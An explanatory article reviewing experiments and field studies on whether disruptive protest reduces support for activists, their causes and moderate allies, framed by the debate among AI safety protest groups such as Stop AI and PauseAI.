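# The activist's dilemma and the debate over disruptive AI safety protest

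## What is the activist's dilemma, and what did the 2020 experiments find?

The activist's dilemma is the claim that the protest actions that win a movement attention also reduce public support for it. It bears on whether groups that want to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence help or harm their cause by blocking an AI company's doors. One such group, Stop AI, practises civil disobedience (open, nonviolent lawbreaking, usually with arrest accepted). Police arrested three of its members in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

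*The activist's dilemma* (2020) is a psychology paper by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff. AI safety campaigners, including people in the strictly lawful group PauseAI, cite it when they argue about disruptive protest, though none of its six experiments concerns AI.

Feinberg is a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, where Kovacheff was a doctoral student, and Willer is a sociologist at Stanford. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the research began when protesters blocked Feinberg's path as he walked across the Berkeley campus. He supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them afterwards.

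Arguments about protest often confuse support for a movement with support for its cause. Support for the movement means approving of the people who protest, or being willing to join them. Support for the cause means agreeing with what they want, such as a new law or an end to some practice. A driver stuck behind a blockade may lose all patience with the protesters and still agree with their demands. Support for a movement's more moderate allies is a third matter, and the six experiments provide little evidence about it.

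In the 2020 paper, an extreme protest action is behaviour that observers perceive as "harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both". The action need not be violent, and the category is broad enough to include both an ugly chant and a blocked highway. Willer has since applied the finding to the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Social identification is the sense of being similar to a group or belonging to it. Kovacheff described it to the Stanford Social Innovation Review as a "huge motivator", since people want to do things for groups they feel part of.

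### The experiments

The six studies were vignette experiments, in which the researchers randomly gave participants different descriptions of a protest, then asked everyone the same questions. Because the assignment was random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be chance must come from the descriptions. *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (Dolan, 2020) reported a total sample of 3,399 people. The researchers recruited participants across the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered three of the studies, meaning they put their predictions and methods on record before collecting the data. In all six, they asked how far participants supported the movement and whether they would join it at a future event.

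*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2017), an earlier working paper version of the work, covers three of the causes (animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to Donald Trump).

Study 1 of the working paper used an invented animal rights group named Free the Vulnerable. One set of participants read that its activists had marched peacefully. Two other sets read about unlawful acts modelled on those of real activists, such as breaking into an animal testing facility, at two levels of severity. Participants then rated how extreme the behaviour was, how much they identified with the movement and how much they supported it. Feinberg and colleagues reported these average ratings, where a higher number means more identification or more support:

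| Protest described | Identification with the movement | Support for the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| Extreme | 2.48 | 2.60 |
| Highly extreme | 2.28 | 2.62 |

Support dropped by about half a point between the peaceful march and the first level of lawbreaking, then stopped dropping, while identification kept falling. One reading is that the public starts to object somewhere around the break-in and does not much care how much further the activists go, but a single experiment is weak evidence for that.

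The table also has no control condition, meaning a set of participants who read about no protest at all. Without one, the study can show only that a break-in does worse than a march. It can't show whether the break-in made Free the Vulnerable less popular than it would have been with no protest. That comparison would be odd here anyway, because nobody had heard of the group before reading about it.

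In the Black Lives Matter experiment, participants read a news article about a march, and in one version the marchers chanted about frying police officers "like bacon". Participants who read the version without the chant supported the movement more, according to *The Activist's Dilemma*, a Washington Examiner article from early 2017. In the working paper, participants saw the chanting protesters as more extreme and supported them less, whether or not the participants were Black and whatever their political ideology.

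The anti-Trump experiment is the most informative of the three because it had a control group. Of the other two groups, one saw a moderate protest and the other saw protesters block a busy street near a Trump rally, causing a traffic jam. Feinberg and colleagues measured how support for Trump changed in each group. It barely moved in the control and moderate groups but rose in the group that saw the blockade (F(1, 108) = 5.80, p = .018, as quoted in the Washington Examiner). The p-value means that if the blockade had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance in about 18 of every 1,000 such experiments. Feinberg told Campus Reform, in *STUDY: Extreme protest tactics likely to backfire*, that the rise appeared regardless of participants' political ideology and was the result that most startled the team.

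The result is striking, but the study was fairly small: judging by the 108 in the formula, the test included a little over a hundred people. The quoted figures also compare each group with its own starting point, which is weaker than comparing the groups with one another, although this may not matter much because the other two groups moved so little. The protesters also held up Trump supporters who were driving to see him, so participants who felt sorry for the drivers could easily express it by warming to Trump. Most blockades don't involve such an obvious opponent for the public to side with.

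The 2020 paper extended the work to other causes, including abortion and both sides of the gun control debate, according to the University of Toronto's press release, *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). In the extreme version of the abortion experiment, anti-abortion activists blocked the entrance of a clinic, which is about as close as any of the documented scenarios comes to blocking an office door. Even conservative participants supported the movement less after reading about it, according to *Activist's Dilemma*, an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. Liberals likewise lost support for anti-Trump protesters who blocked the road. Willer said the team had expected people to show deference to activists from their own political camp and was "very surprised" at how consistent the effect was.

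That consistency is the strongest part of the evidence. Support for the protesters fell even among people who already leaned towards them, so a movement has more reason to take the finding seriously than if only its opponents disliked blockades.

### Why support falls

Feinberg and colleagues propose a chain of four steps. Observers judge the action immoral, typically because it seems to hurt someone or interfere with other people's freedom. They then feel less emotional connection to the movement, so they identify less with the people in it, which makes them less inclined to support it. In all six studies, the researchers found that lower identification accounted for the loss of support. They tested the full chain in Studies 4 to 6.

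They did so with mediation analysis, a statistical method for asking whether one thing affects another by way of something in between. In the simplest version, let X be 1 for participants who read about the extreme protest and 0 for those who read about the moderate one, let M be their identification with the movement, and let Y be their support for it. The analyst fits two equations:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

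Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

Here i₁ and i₂ are constants, and e₁ and e₂ stand for everything the equations leave out. The number a is the effect of the extreme version on identification, and b is how much support rises with each extra point of identification among people who read the same version. Their product, ab, is the indirect effect, the part of the change in support that occurs through identification. The rest of the change is the direct effect, c′, so the total effect is c′ + ab. A serial mediation, used for the four-step chain, puts several variables in sequence between X and Y and multiplies the coefficients that link them.

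The weak point is b, the link between identification with the movement and support. Participants were randomly assigned a protest to read about, so a, the protest's effect on identification, has a clear causal meaning. But their identification was only measured by questionnaire, so b is a correlation.

The correlation could arise without the proposed chain in two ways. Some people may be warmer towards activists in general and give higher ratings on every question. The proposed order may also be wrong. A reader annoyed by a traffic jam may first turn against the protesters, and only when asked decide that what they did was immoral and that they are not his sort of people. Data produced this way can fit the four-step model very well. Adding links makes the problem worse, because each link after the first is another correlation between answers that the same person gave in the same sitting.

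The means from Study 1 also don't quite fit the chain. Identification fell by 0.20 between the extreme and the highly extreme protest, while support did not fall. This may be noise, but if identification drives support as directly as it does in the model, one would expect support to fall further.

A better test would deliberately change a middle step. In the Stanford article, the researchers suggest that protesters who block traffic could hold signs explaining why the matter is urgent, so that onlookers are less likely to attribute the blockade to bad character. An experiment could show the same blockade with and without the signs. If the signs made the action seem less immoral and support recovered, the evidence for the first link in the chain would be much stronger. None of this casts doubt on the main result, that participants supported the movement less after the extreme version, because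 that comparison rests on random assignment and needs no mediation analysis.

### The effect on the cause

To someone deciding whether to block a door, the cause probably matters more than the popularity of the people blocking it. *The activist's dilemma* reports in its abstract that in five of the six studies, "negative reactions to extreme protest actions" made people less supportive of the movement's main cause as well. People's ideology and prior views on the issue made little difference.

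Feinberg put it more bluntly in 2017, when he told Campus Reform that extreme protest decreases support for "the activists, their movement, and their cause". The abstract describes only a loss of support that comes through people's negative reactions, which is an indirect effect like ab above. An indirect effect can be negative while the total effect is close to zero, because something else may offset it. A blockade, for example, might put readers off the activists but also persuade some of them that the issue must be serious. So the five-of-six result does not by itself establish that, in five studies, people who read about the extreme protest agreed with the cause less, on average, than people who read about the moderate one. The rise in support for Trump is more direct evidence of harm to a cause, but it comes from a single experiment about a very polarising figure.

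According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers think activists who block a highway for the environment might lead the public to care less about conservation in general. But they think one extreme protest is unlikely to change people's minds about a cause whose morality has been debated for decades. Abortion is one such cause. Conservatives who read about the blocked clinic turned against the activists, but probably few of them changed their view of abortion.

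### The missing half of the dilemma

The experiments measured only the loss of support, though people who cite the paper often take it to have shown a gain in attention as well. Feinberg and colleagues took that gain from earlier research. In the abstract, they say the dilemma follows when their results are "taken together with prior research" on how extreme protest raises awareness and puts pressure on institutions. Kovacheff likewise told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that previous studies had shown that the media favour dramatic and sensational events.

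The activist's dilemma is a tradeoff between attention and support, but the six studies measured only the effect on support. They don't show how much extra attention would make up for a loss of support. Suppose a march reaches ten thousand people and a blockade reaches a million, each of whom likes the activists slightly less than if they had marched. The studies can't show which group of activists is better off, because the researchers showed participants a protest in either case and so held exposure constant.

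### What activists expect

The researchers also ran an exploratory pilot study to learn whether activists anticipate this problem. They surveyed 121 activists, chosen from 2,000 applicants, and 94% said they were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme protest actions. Further questioning showed that they believed such actions would increase popular support for their causes, whereas the experiments had found that these actions reduced it.

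Stanford Graduate School of Business offers two explanations. Activists care so much about an issue that they may assume the general public feels nearly as strongly, or they may struggle to see it from the viewpoint of someone who has never thought about it.

"Somewhat willing" is an easy threshold to meet, and 121 people who applied to take part in a study may not be typical of activists. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, a research summary written for animal advocates, also describes activist surveys from the earlier version of the work. In those surveys, the activists who believed most firmly that extreme tactics raise awareness did not believe that those tactics win converts. Faunalytics guesses that these activists were more experienced. If so, some activists know about the trade-off and accept it, and telling them about the experiments would not change what they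 do.

### Exceptions and advice

Feinberg and colleagues do not claim that extreme protest always fails. The American, French, Russian and Cuban revolutions all won broad popular support, and Willer says a complete theory would have to account for them. He suggests that the opponent matters, and that people who fight a repressive dictatorship may keep their moral standing because they are "striking back against a very immoral agent". According to Faunalytics, the researchers also note that the same could hold when a state puts down a protest violently, and that a tactic that reduces support in the short run could raise awareness over a longer period. A questionnaire filled in minutes after reading an article could not detect that longer-term effect.

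The American civil rights movement is harder for the theory to explain, because its activists were both nonviolent and highly disruptive. They marched on roads and bridges and broke segregation laws until the police arrested them, but they still won popular support, according to the Stanford article. The article concludes that a modern movement could do the same.

Some protesters are not trying to win public support. In a passage that Dolan quotes, the researchers note that activists who think change is nearly impossible may act to express themselves or for catharsis. They add that a few dissidents can draw others into extreme behaviour that the movement never planned. In these cases, public support is the wrong measure of whether protesters achieved what they intended, although the public will presumably react the same way whatever their intentions were.

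The researchers advise activists to be clear about what they want from a protest and to weigh their options accordingly. Kovacheff suggests that movements try to appear more moral and build closer emotional ties with the public, which follows from the proposed causal chain.

The most specific suggestion is that a little-known movement might use more extreme action at first, to get noticed, and turn moderate later to keep and build support. This is a reasonable inference from the two halves of the dilemma, but the experiments did not test it, since they compared reactions to single protests. It also assumes that the public will forgive or forget the early phase, and the Stanford article warns elsewhere that activists who seem to violate other people's rights risk alienating the public permanently.

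## Does disruption damage the cause, or only the people who disrupt?

In October 2022, two activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery. Critics, including the climate scientist Michael Mann, shared *The activist's dilemma* as evidence that such actions hurt the climate cause. James Ozden, who worked at the protest research group Social Change Lab, called the paper "a total gem" in *why i could be wrong about soupgate* but argued that people were reading too much into it.

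Ozden objected that the experiments gave both kinds of protest audiences of the same size, when an extreme protest would usually reach far more people. He also pointed out that five of the six experiments had no control condition, so they could not test the claim, made by most of the critics, that throwing soup was worse than doing nothing.

Willer replied to Ozden that activists rarely choose between an extreme protest and no protest. They usually choose between an extreme protest and a moderate one, so the researchers compared those two. But extreme and moderate protests don't reach the same people, so the comparison with no protest still matters.

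### Reach and sign

Ozden's model multiplies a protest's effect on each person who sees it by the number of people who see it. For a whole population:

Total effect = share of the public reached × average change per person reached

The change is in points of support for the cause, compared with seeing no protest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented protest | Share reached | Average change | Total effect |
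|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1% | +4 points | +0.04 points |
| Blockade, if people warm to the cause | 50% | +1 point | +0.5 points |
| Blockade, if people cool on the cause | 50% | −1 point | −0.5 points |

A researcher who showed some people the march and others the blockade would find that the blockade did worse in both cases, by 3 points or by 5. But in one case the blockade does more than twelve times as much good overall as the march, and in the other it does serious harm. More publicity increases the total good if the effect on each person is positive, and the total harm if it is negative.

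Ozden accepts this. He thinks some nonviolent actions are too radical, and he remained "quite unsure" whether the soup had helped or harmed the climate movement.

In practice, disruptive protest can draw much more attention than less disruptive protest, but it doesn't always. Climate Matters' *Study of the Month* describes an analysis by Meyer and colleagues of about five million German-language posts on Twitter/X. Posts about Last Generation, a group known for gluing its members to roads, drew nearly ten times as much engagement as posts about the school strikers of Fridays for Future. Engagement includes angry replies, so it is only a rough guide to reach. Just Stop Oil drew much less attention when it blockaded oil depots in April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Google searches for the group peaked at only 3% of Extinction Rebellion's peak, according to Social Change Lab's *Disruptive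 climate protests in the UK*.

Of the experiments in "The Activist's Dilemma" (2020), only the anti-Trump study had a control condition, and support for Trump rose among participants who read about the blockade. Ozden noticed that the news report they read described motorists driving into oncoming traffic because of the protesters, so participants may have been reacting to the danger as much as to the obstruction. He contrasted this study with a 2020 experiment by Dylan Bugden, in which civil disobedience raised Americans' support for the climate movement compared with a control group, though by less than a peaceful march did.

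### Comparisons with no protest

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. It has the largest sample of the experiments here and the worst results for activists. The protests were a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control condition, the extreme actions left participants less favourable to the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These drops were larger for more extreme actions.

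With 8,001 participants, even a small drop in support can be statistically significant, so significance alone does not show how much support activists would lose. But support fell for the cause as well as for the protesters, and when that happens, reaching more people makes things worse.

Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, got a more mixed result. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), some of her participants read a news article about a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain, while the control group read nothing. Readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely to name climate change as a major issue, so the protests raised its salience (how prominent it is in people's minds, whatever their opinion of it). But readers were also slightly less supportive of the activists' demands. Danes who read about a blockade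 against new motorways became more supportive of new motorways. General concern about climate change stayed the same.

Vandeweerdt and a co-author reported preliminary results from a broader test in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. They collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. This comes close to measuring the "average change per person reached" in Ozden's calculation, because the public had actually seen these articles.

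The share of people who named the environment among the country's top problems rose by 13%, from a baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. These changes are probably in percentage points, since a relative rise of 13% in the first figure would be less than two points and hard to detect in groups of this size.

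The gain in policy support matters most for the cause, but it is the least certain of the three results. A simple comparison of two percentages in groups this size has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the result presumably depends on a more sensitive analysis. Vandeweerdt and her co-author lean towards thinking the activism did more good than harm. When they asked twelve colleagues which result was more important, six chose policy support, one chose environmentalist identity and five thought it too uncertain to call.

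In *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, Mannoni (2026) found no clear effect on the cause in either direction. In her experiment on 1,004 Italians, one group read a short news report about activists targeting the Mona Lisa and the other read nothing. Readers broadly disapproved of the tactic, but they were no less concerned about the environment, inclined to vote for green parties or likely to give a one-euro bonus to an environmental organisation. The study was large enough to detect effects of around 10%, so it could easily have missed a change of one or two points. There had also been more of these protests in Italy than in any other country, and many participants had probably made up their minds already.

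After the soup-throwing, Mann also ran his own survey with Patterson, a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, they reported that 46% of 1,031 American adults said such actions decreased their support for efforts to address climate change, while 40% said the actions made no difference and 13% said their support increased. Even among Democrats, more reported a decrease (27%) than an increase (21%).

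The survey also contained an experiment. Half the respondents answered the protest question before saying whether fossil fuel use endangers public health, and the other half answered it afterwards. The order made no significant difference to their belief about fossil fuels.

People often misjudge what changes their opinions, and saying "it decreases my support" is an easy way to express irritation with disruptive protesters, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of a real loss of support. The experiment doesn't rule out such a loss either, because it consisted of a single question about protest and measured a factual belief. A respondent could still believe that fossil fuels are harmful but become less enthusiastic about a carbon tax.

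### Protesters and their demands

Other experiments compare disruptive protest with moderate protest. They can test whether people who dislike the protesters also turn against the cause, but not whether a blockade is better than no protest.

In *Worth the Risk?*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) gave 1,698 people in Germany a fictional news report about a climate protest at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park beside the ministry, and in the others they blocked the adjacent street. Average support for the protesters' actions, on a scale from 1 to 11, was 8.0 when they stood in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. Support for their demands did not differ significantly between the versions.

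The sample was left-leaning and two-thirds male, although the pattern was much the same in the groups it underrepresented. A more serious problem is that 23% of those who read about the park later said that the protesters had blocked a street. Some readers seem to have assumed this because German climate activists were so well known for roadblocks. That confusion would shrink any difference between the groups, but the two-point gap in support for the actions still appeared, so any effect on support for the demands was probably much smaller than that.

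Jarren Nylund and colleagues found a similar split, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They ran one study with 178 Australian psychology students and another with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a building and spray-painted it. In both studies, reading about the blockade reduced support for the activist group. The researchers also asked the British participants about the wider cause. Reading about the blockade left them more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than reading about the rally did. Nylund said the team found no evidence of lower support for the wider movement, though a sample of 511 could miss a small loss.

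It made no difference whether the activists targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shopping centre. This is a little surprising, since one might expect the public to be more forgiving when protesters inconvenience the company they blame. Nylund suggests that participants saw both office workers and shoppers as ordinary people.

Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, describes in *Just Stop Oil* (2022) how he and his students changed the way news reports portrayed nonviolent protesters. The hostile reports reduced support for the protesters but did not affect support for their demands. The team repeated this with British, American and Polish participants and with protests about racial justice, abortion rights and climate change.

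Davis's approach is close to the test that the 2020 paper's four-step explanation needs, because he deliberately changed people's attitudes to the protesters instead of just measuring them. If his results are right, people can come to dislike protesters without turning against the cause. But he had not yet published the experiments when he described them, and he gave no sample sizes.

### Why the results differ

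The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Disruptive protest tends to raise the salience of climate change and hardly reduces general concern about it, but sometimes reduces support for a specific demand. These results are compatible, because most people settled their general view of climate change years ago, while few have a firm opinion about a particular motorway. Nylund likewise suggests that support for climate action may be resilient because the issue is so widely recognised. If so, disruptive protest may be riskier for a newer cause, on which most people have not yet formed a view.

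This doesn't explain why support for climate policies fell in the French experiment but rose in the British one. The countries, the policies and the protests all differed. The British participants also read real articles. A fair number of these covered harsh legal measures against activists, which may have won the activists some sympathy. Testing both sets of materials on the same population would help explain the difference.

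The news source can matter too. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) studied Extinction Rebellion's blockades of central London in April 2019. In an experiment with 1,441 people, some watched a BBC clip about the blockades, some watched a video by the activists and some read a Daily Mail article. The control group watched a clip about Shakespeare's house. The activists' video increased dissatisfaction with the government's record on climate change, but the BBC clip and the Mail article did not. The BBC clip slightly increased support for disruption, while the Mail article slightly reduced people's willingness to take part in activism. None of the three had an overall effect on environmental concern.

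It also matters who is protesting. De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025), in *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, described the same protest actions to 2,528 Dutch participants but varied whether farmers or climate activists carried them out. Disruption reduced support for both groups, but the farmers kept more of their support. The experiment measured support for the protesters, not for their causes, but it suggests that activists can't assume a blockade will always reduce support by the same amount.

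### Evidence from real protests

A natural experiment uses chance variation in the world to estimate cause and effect. Studies of protests usually use rain, which keeps people at home. Researchers compare places where unexpected rain fell on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry.

Madestam and colleagues (2013) used rain to estimate the effect of the Tea Party rallies of April 2009. Rain on the day reduced the Republican share of the vote at a later election by about one percentage point, which implies that the rallies had helped. The Democratic share did not rise, so the rallies may have brought supporters out to vote without changing many minds. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970. Places where it rained had less support for environmental spending in later surveys. They also had more birth defects in the 1980s, which would make sense if the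 demonstrations reduced pollution.

Both teams also tested rain on hundreds of other dates, when it should have had no effect. In the Tea Party study, rain on the day of the rallies predicted the vote more strongly than rain on almost all of the other dates. The Earth Day study passed a similar test.

A 2021 study by Klein Teeselink and Melios reported that the Black Lives Matter protests affected the 2020 presidential vote. But rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during the protests, and six of the nine comparison periods gave statistically significant results. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because wet spells tend to follow one another. That is possible, but the pattern could equally come from some other difference between wet and dry places, so the study is poor evidence that the protests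 changed votes.

The successful studies are good evidence that large, mostly peaceful gatherings can help a cause, but they provide little evidence about small disruptive actions. Their method depends on rain reducing the size of a crowd, and rain probably wouldn't deter ten people who have resolved to glue themselves to a road.

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black protest in the 1960s compares tactics more directly. He used rain to estimate the effect of violent protests and found that they reduced votes for the movement's side. Nonviolent protests were associated with gains, but that part of the study is observational, so the gains may have other causes. Joly and colleagues quote his argument that media coverage helps a movement when nonviolent protesters are repressed. They tested a mild version, in which a driver tried to pull a protester off the road. Support for the protesters' actions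 was 5.6, not significantly different from the 5.9 for the ordinary blockade. For ethical reasons, they could not show participants anything like the violence that civil rights marchers faced. A few activists arrested without incident would not gain sympathy from repression.

The London blockades of 2019 were large and disruptive, with more than 1,000 arrests. Kenward and Brick surveyed a panel of 832 people before, during and after them, although many dropped out. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%, and environmental concern rose slightly. The blockades may not have caused that rise, because school strikes and a David Attenborough documentary also drew attention to the climate that year. Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data collection, and Kenward was a member of the group.

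Insulate Britain is a closer match for a small group with unpopular tactics. In September 2021 its members began blocking the M25, the motorway around London, to demand that the government insulate homes. In polling afterwards, many people said they expected the roadblocks to turn others against the group's aims. Yet Davis found that mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the following months. He left out "insulate" so the group's name did not inflate the count.

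This is good evidence that the issue became more salient, but it doesn't prove that the group caused all of the increase. Gas prices rose sharply that autumn and Britain hosted a UN climate summit, and either could have prompted articles about insulation. Word counts also don't measure whether readers came to favour the policy.

Social Change Lab commissioned three polls on Just Stop Oil's April 2022 campaign, each of about 2,000 people, before, during and near the end of the protests. In the last poll, 18% supported the protests and 56% opposed them. But average support for the group's goals, on a seven-point scale, was 4.61 in the first poll and 4.67 in the last, not a significant change. The polls would probably have shown a large backlash against those goals, but other events, including the war in Ukraine, could have hidden a small one.

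Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, studied protests by Last Generation in Germany, where the median action involved about ten people. He compared survey answers from just before and just after 29 protests with answers from places that had no protest at the time. Worry about the climate rose by an estimated 3 percentage points, but the margin of error, from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12, is too wide to show whether worry rose or fell. The method also misses the effect of national news coverage, which reached both groups of places and was much of what Last Generation wanted.

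## Can a radical group help its moderate allies?

A disruptive group that loses public support may still help more moderate groups with the same goal. A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest, and a radical flank effect is the change it causes in support for the movement's moderates. The effect is positive if they gain support and negative if they lose it. If the effect is positive, a blockade could help PauseAI even while making Stop AI less popular.

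A radical group could make its moderate allies look better or worse. Someone who has just heard about climate activists gluing themselves to a road may find a group that organises petitions reasonable in comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. But the same person may decide that all climate activists are alike and think worse of the petitioners too, which psychologists call assimilation.

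Moderates can also gain without changing anyone's opinion of them. A company or government facing disruption may prefer to settle with a moderate group rather than keep fighting the radicals. When Rainforest Action Network threatened the office supplier Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

The political scientist Devashree Gupta modelled this kind of bargaining as a game in 2002. The moderates decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and then the authorities decide whether to make concessions. If the moderates distance themselves and the authorities make concessions, only the moderates receive them. If the authorities refuse, strong authorities repress the whole movement, while weak authorities leave the radicals to take it over. So in this model, moderates who distance themselves gain only when the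 authorities prefer to make concessions. If the moderates don't distance themselves, any concessions go to the whole movement, and the whole movement also wins if the authorities refuse but are weak. Surveys of the public can't test the model's predictions.

### Donations to the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. He found that moderate organisations such as the NAACP received more money as radical groups emerged, much of it from white donors, although many people believed that militant black activists had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement. Social Change Lab points out that Haines counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as radical, so his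 radical flank was partly nonviolent.

Donations are better evidence than survey answers, because people have to give something up. But nearly half of Haines's income figures were estimates or missing, because two of the more radical organisations would not disclose their full accounts. His figures for the moderates, which matter more here, were thorough. A bigger problem is that donations could have risen for other reasons. The protests made civil rights front-page news, and a donor who had just begun to care about it might have chosen the NAACP simply because he had heard of it.

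Moderates' success may also be a cause of radical tactics rather than a result of them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) note in the introduction to *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention. It is hard to tell from historical records which caused the other.

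### The 2022 experiments

Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the radicals' behaviour. In two online experiments with 2,772 Americans in total, every participant read about two groups in the same movement and rated each. The researchers varied the first group's tactics and demands separately, which gave four versions. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed.

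In the first experiment, on animal rights, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. Its activists used either moderate tactics, such as marches and teach-ins, or radical ones. The radical activists blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused streets with blood and entrails, and some advocated violence against farmers. In the second experiment, on climate change, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years or to end their use within a year. When its tactics were radical, its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

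The moderate group did better when the other group used radical tactics:

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group moderate | Other group radical | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Identification, animal rights (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.20 |
| Identification, climate (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
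| Willingness to act, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

The effect size d, calculated here from the published averages, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. A d of 0.14 is small. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive of the moderates about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

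Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, even though in the animal rights experiment they hurt the radical group far more than its tactics did. Demanding an end to all use of animals cut support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, while radical tactics cut it from 3.94 to 2.99. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group does more than what it writes in a mission statement. Radical tactics helped the moderates more when the radical group's demands were mild (by 0.42 points in the animal rights experiment, compared with 0.05 when the demands were radical), but that difference could be due to chance.

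Feinberg and Willer also wrote *The activist's dilemma*, in which extreme protest reduced support for the protesters. The two papers are compatible because they measure support for different groups. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the radicals by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. People who dislike a blockade can shift their support to moderates in the same movement, although here the moderates gained only about a quarter of what the radicals lost.

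The researchers propose that contrast explains the effect. When the other group used radical tactics, participants rated the moderates' tactics as less radical, identified more with the moderates and supported them more. The researchers tested this sequence with mediation analysis, and they acknowledge that it has the same weakness here as in the 2020 paper. They also found a hint of guilt by association in the climate experiment. Radical tactics led participants to think that other people supported the moderates more, and once the researchers controlled for this, the remaining effect of those tactics on participants' own support was negative.

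Radical tactics did not reduce support for the wider cause, measured by questions about eating less meat and about climate policy. The results also did not depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats, which is a little surprising, since one might expect Republicans to lump all climate activists together.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect, or at least limit what we can conclude from it. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice, as Simpson and colleagues concede. The experiments also compare a moderate group that has a radical ally with one that has a second moderate ally. Nobody read about the moderate group alone, so the experiments can't show whether having a radical ally is better for the group than having no ally.

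### The M25 blockade

The best-known evidence from a real protest comes from November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists climbed the gantries over the M25 and stopped traffic for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and after the campaign (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). The moderate group in the study was Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental organisation. Ostarek and co-author Ozden worked at Social Change Lab, and Simpson led the 2022 experiments.

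Social Change Lab found that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth, but they were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for it.

Support for climate policies rose too, but people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more likely to have become more supportive. The link was slightly negative, though not significantly so. Social Change Lab attributes the rise mostly to COP27, the UN climate summit held at the same time. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who had been cool towards the moderates becoming less supportive of climate policies and those who had been warmer towards them becoming more so. This pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers looked at changes over the fortnight.

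A survey like this is weaker evidence than an experiment because it has no unexposed group. Nearly everyone in Britain could see news of the blockade, so nobody can say how opinion of Friends of the Earth would have changed in those two weeks without it. The summit alone might have raised support for the group. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which a general rise in interest would not explain. This is reasonable, but someone who followed climate news closely that fortnight would have come across both organisations, and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth without changing their mind about policy.

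Awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on average, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.09 in support for Friends of the Earth. Even if that link is entirely causal, growing awareness would have raised support by only about 0.02 points. Average support rose by 0.06, so if both figures use the same scale, awareness accounts for about a third of the rise, and the blockade should not be credited with the whole 2.6 percentage points.

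The measure of awareness is also questionable. Social Change Lab disclosed in an online discussion that around 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation it had made up. Some people evidently like to seem informed, and they may also overstate their support for a respectable charity.

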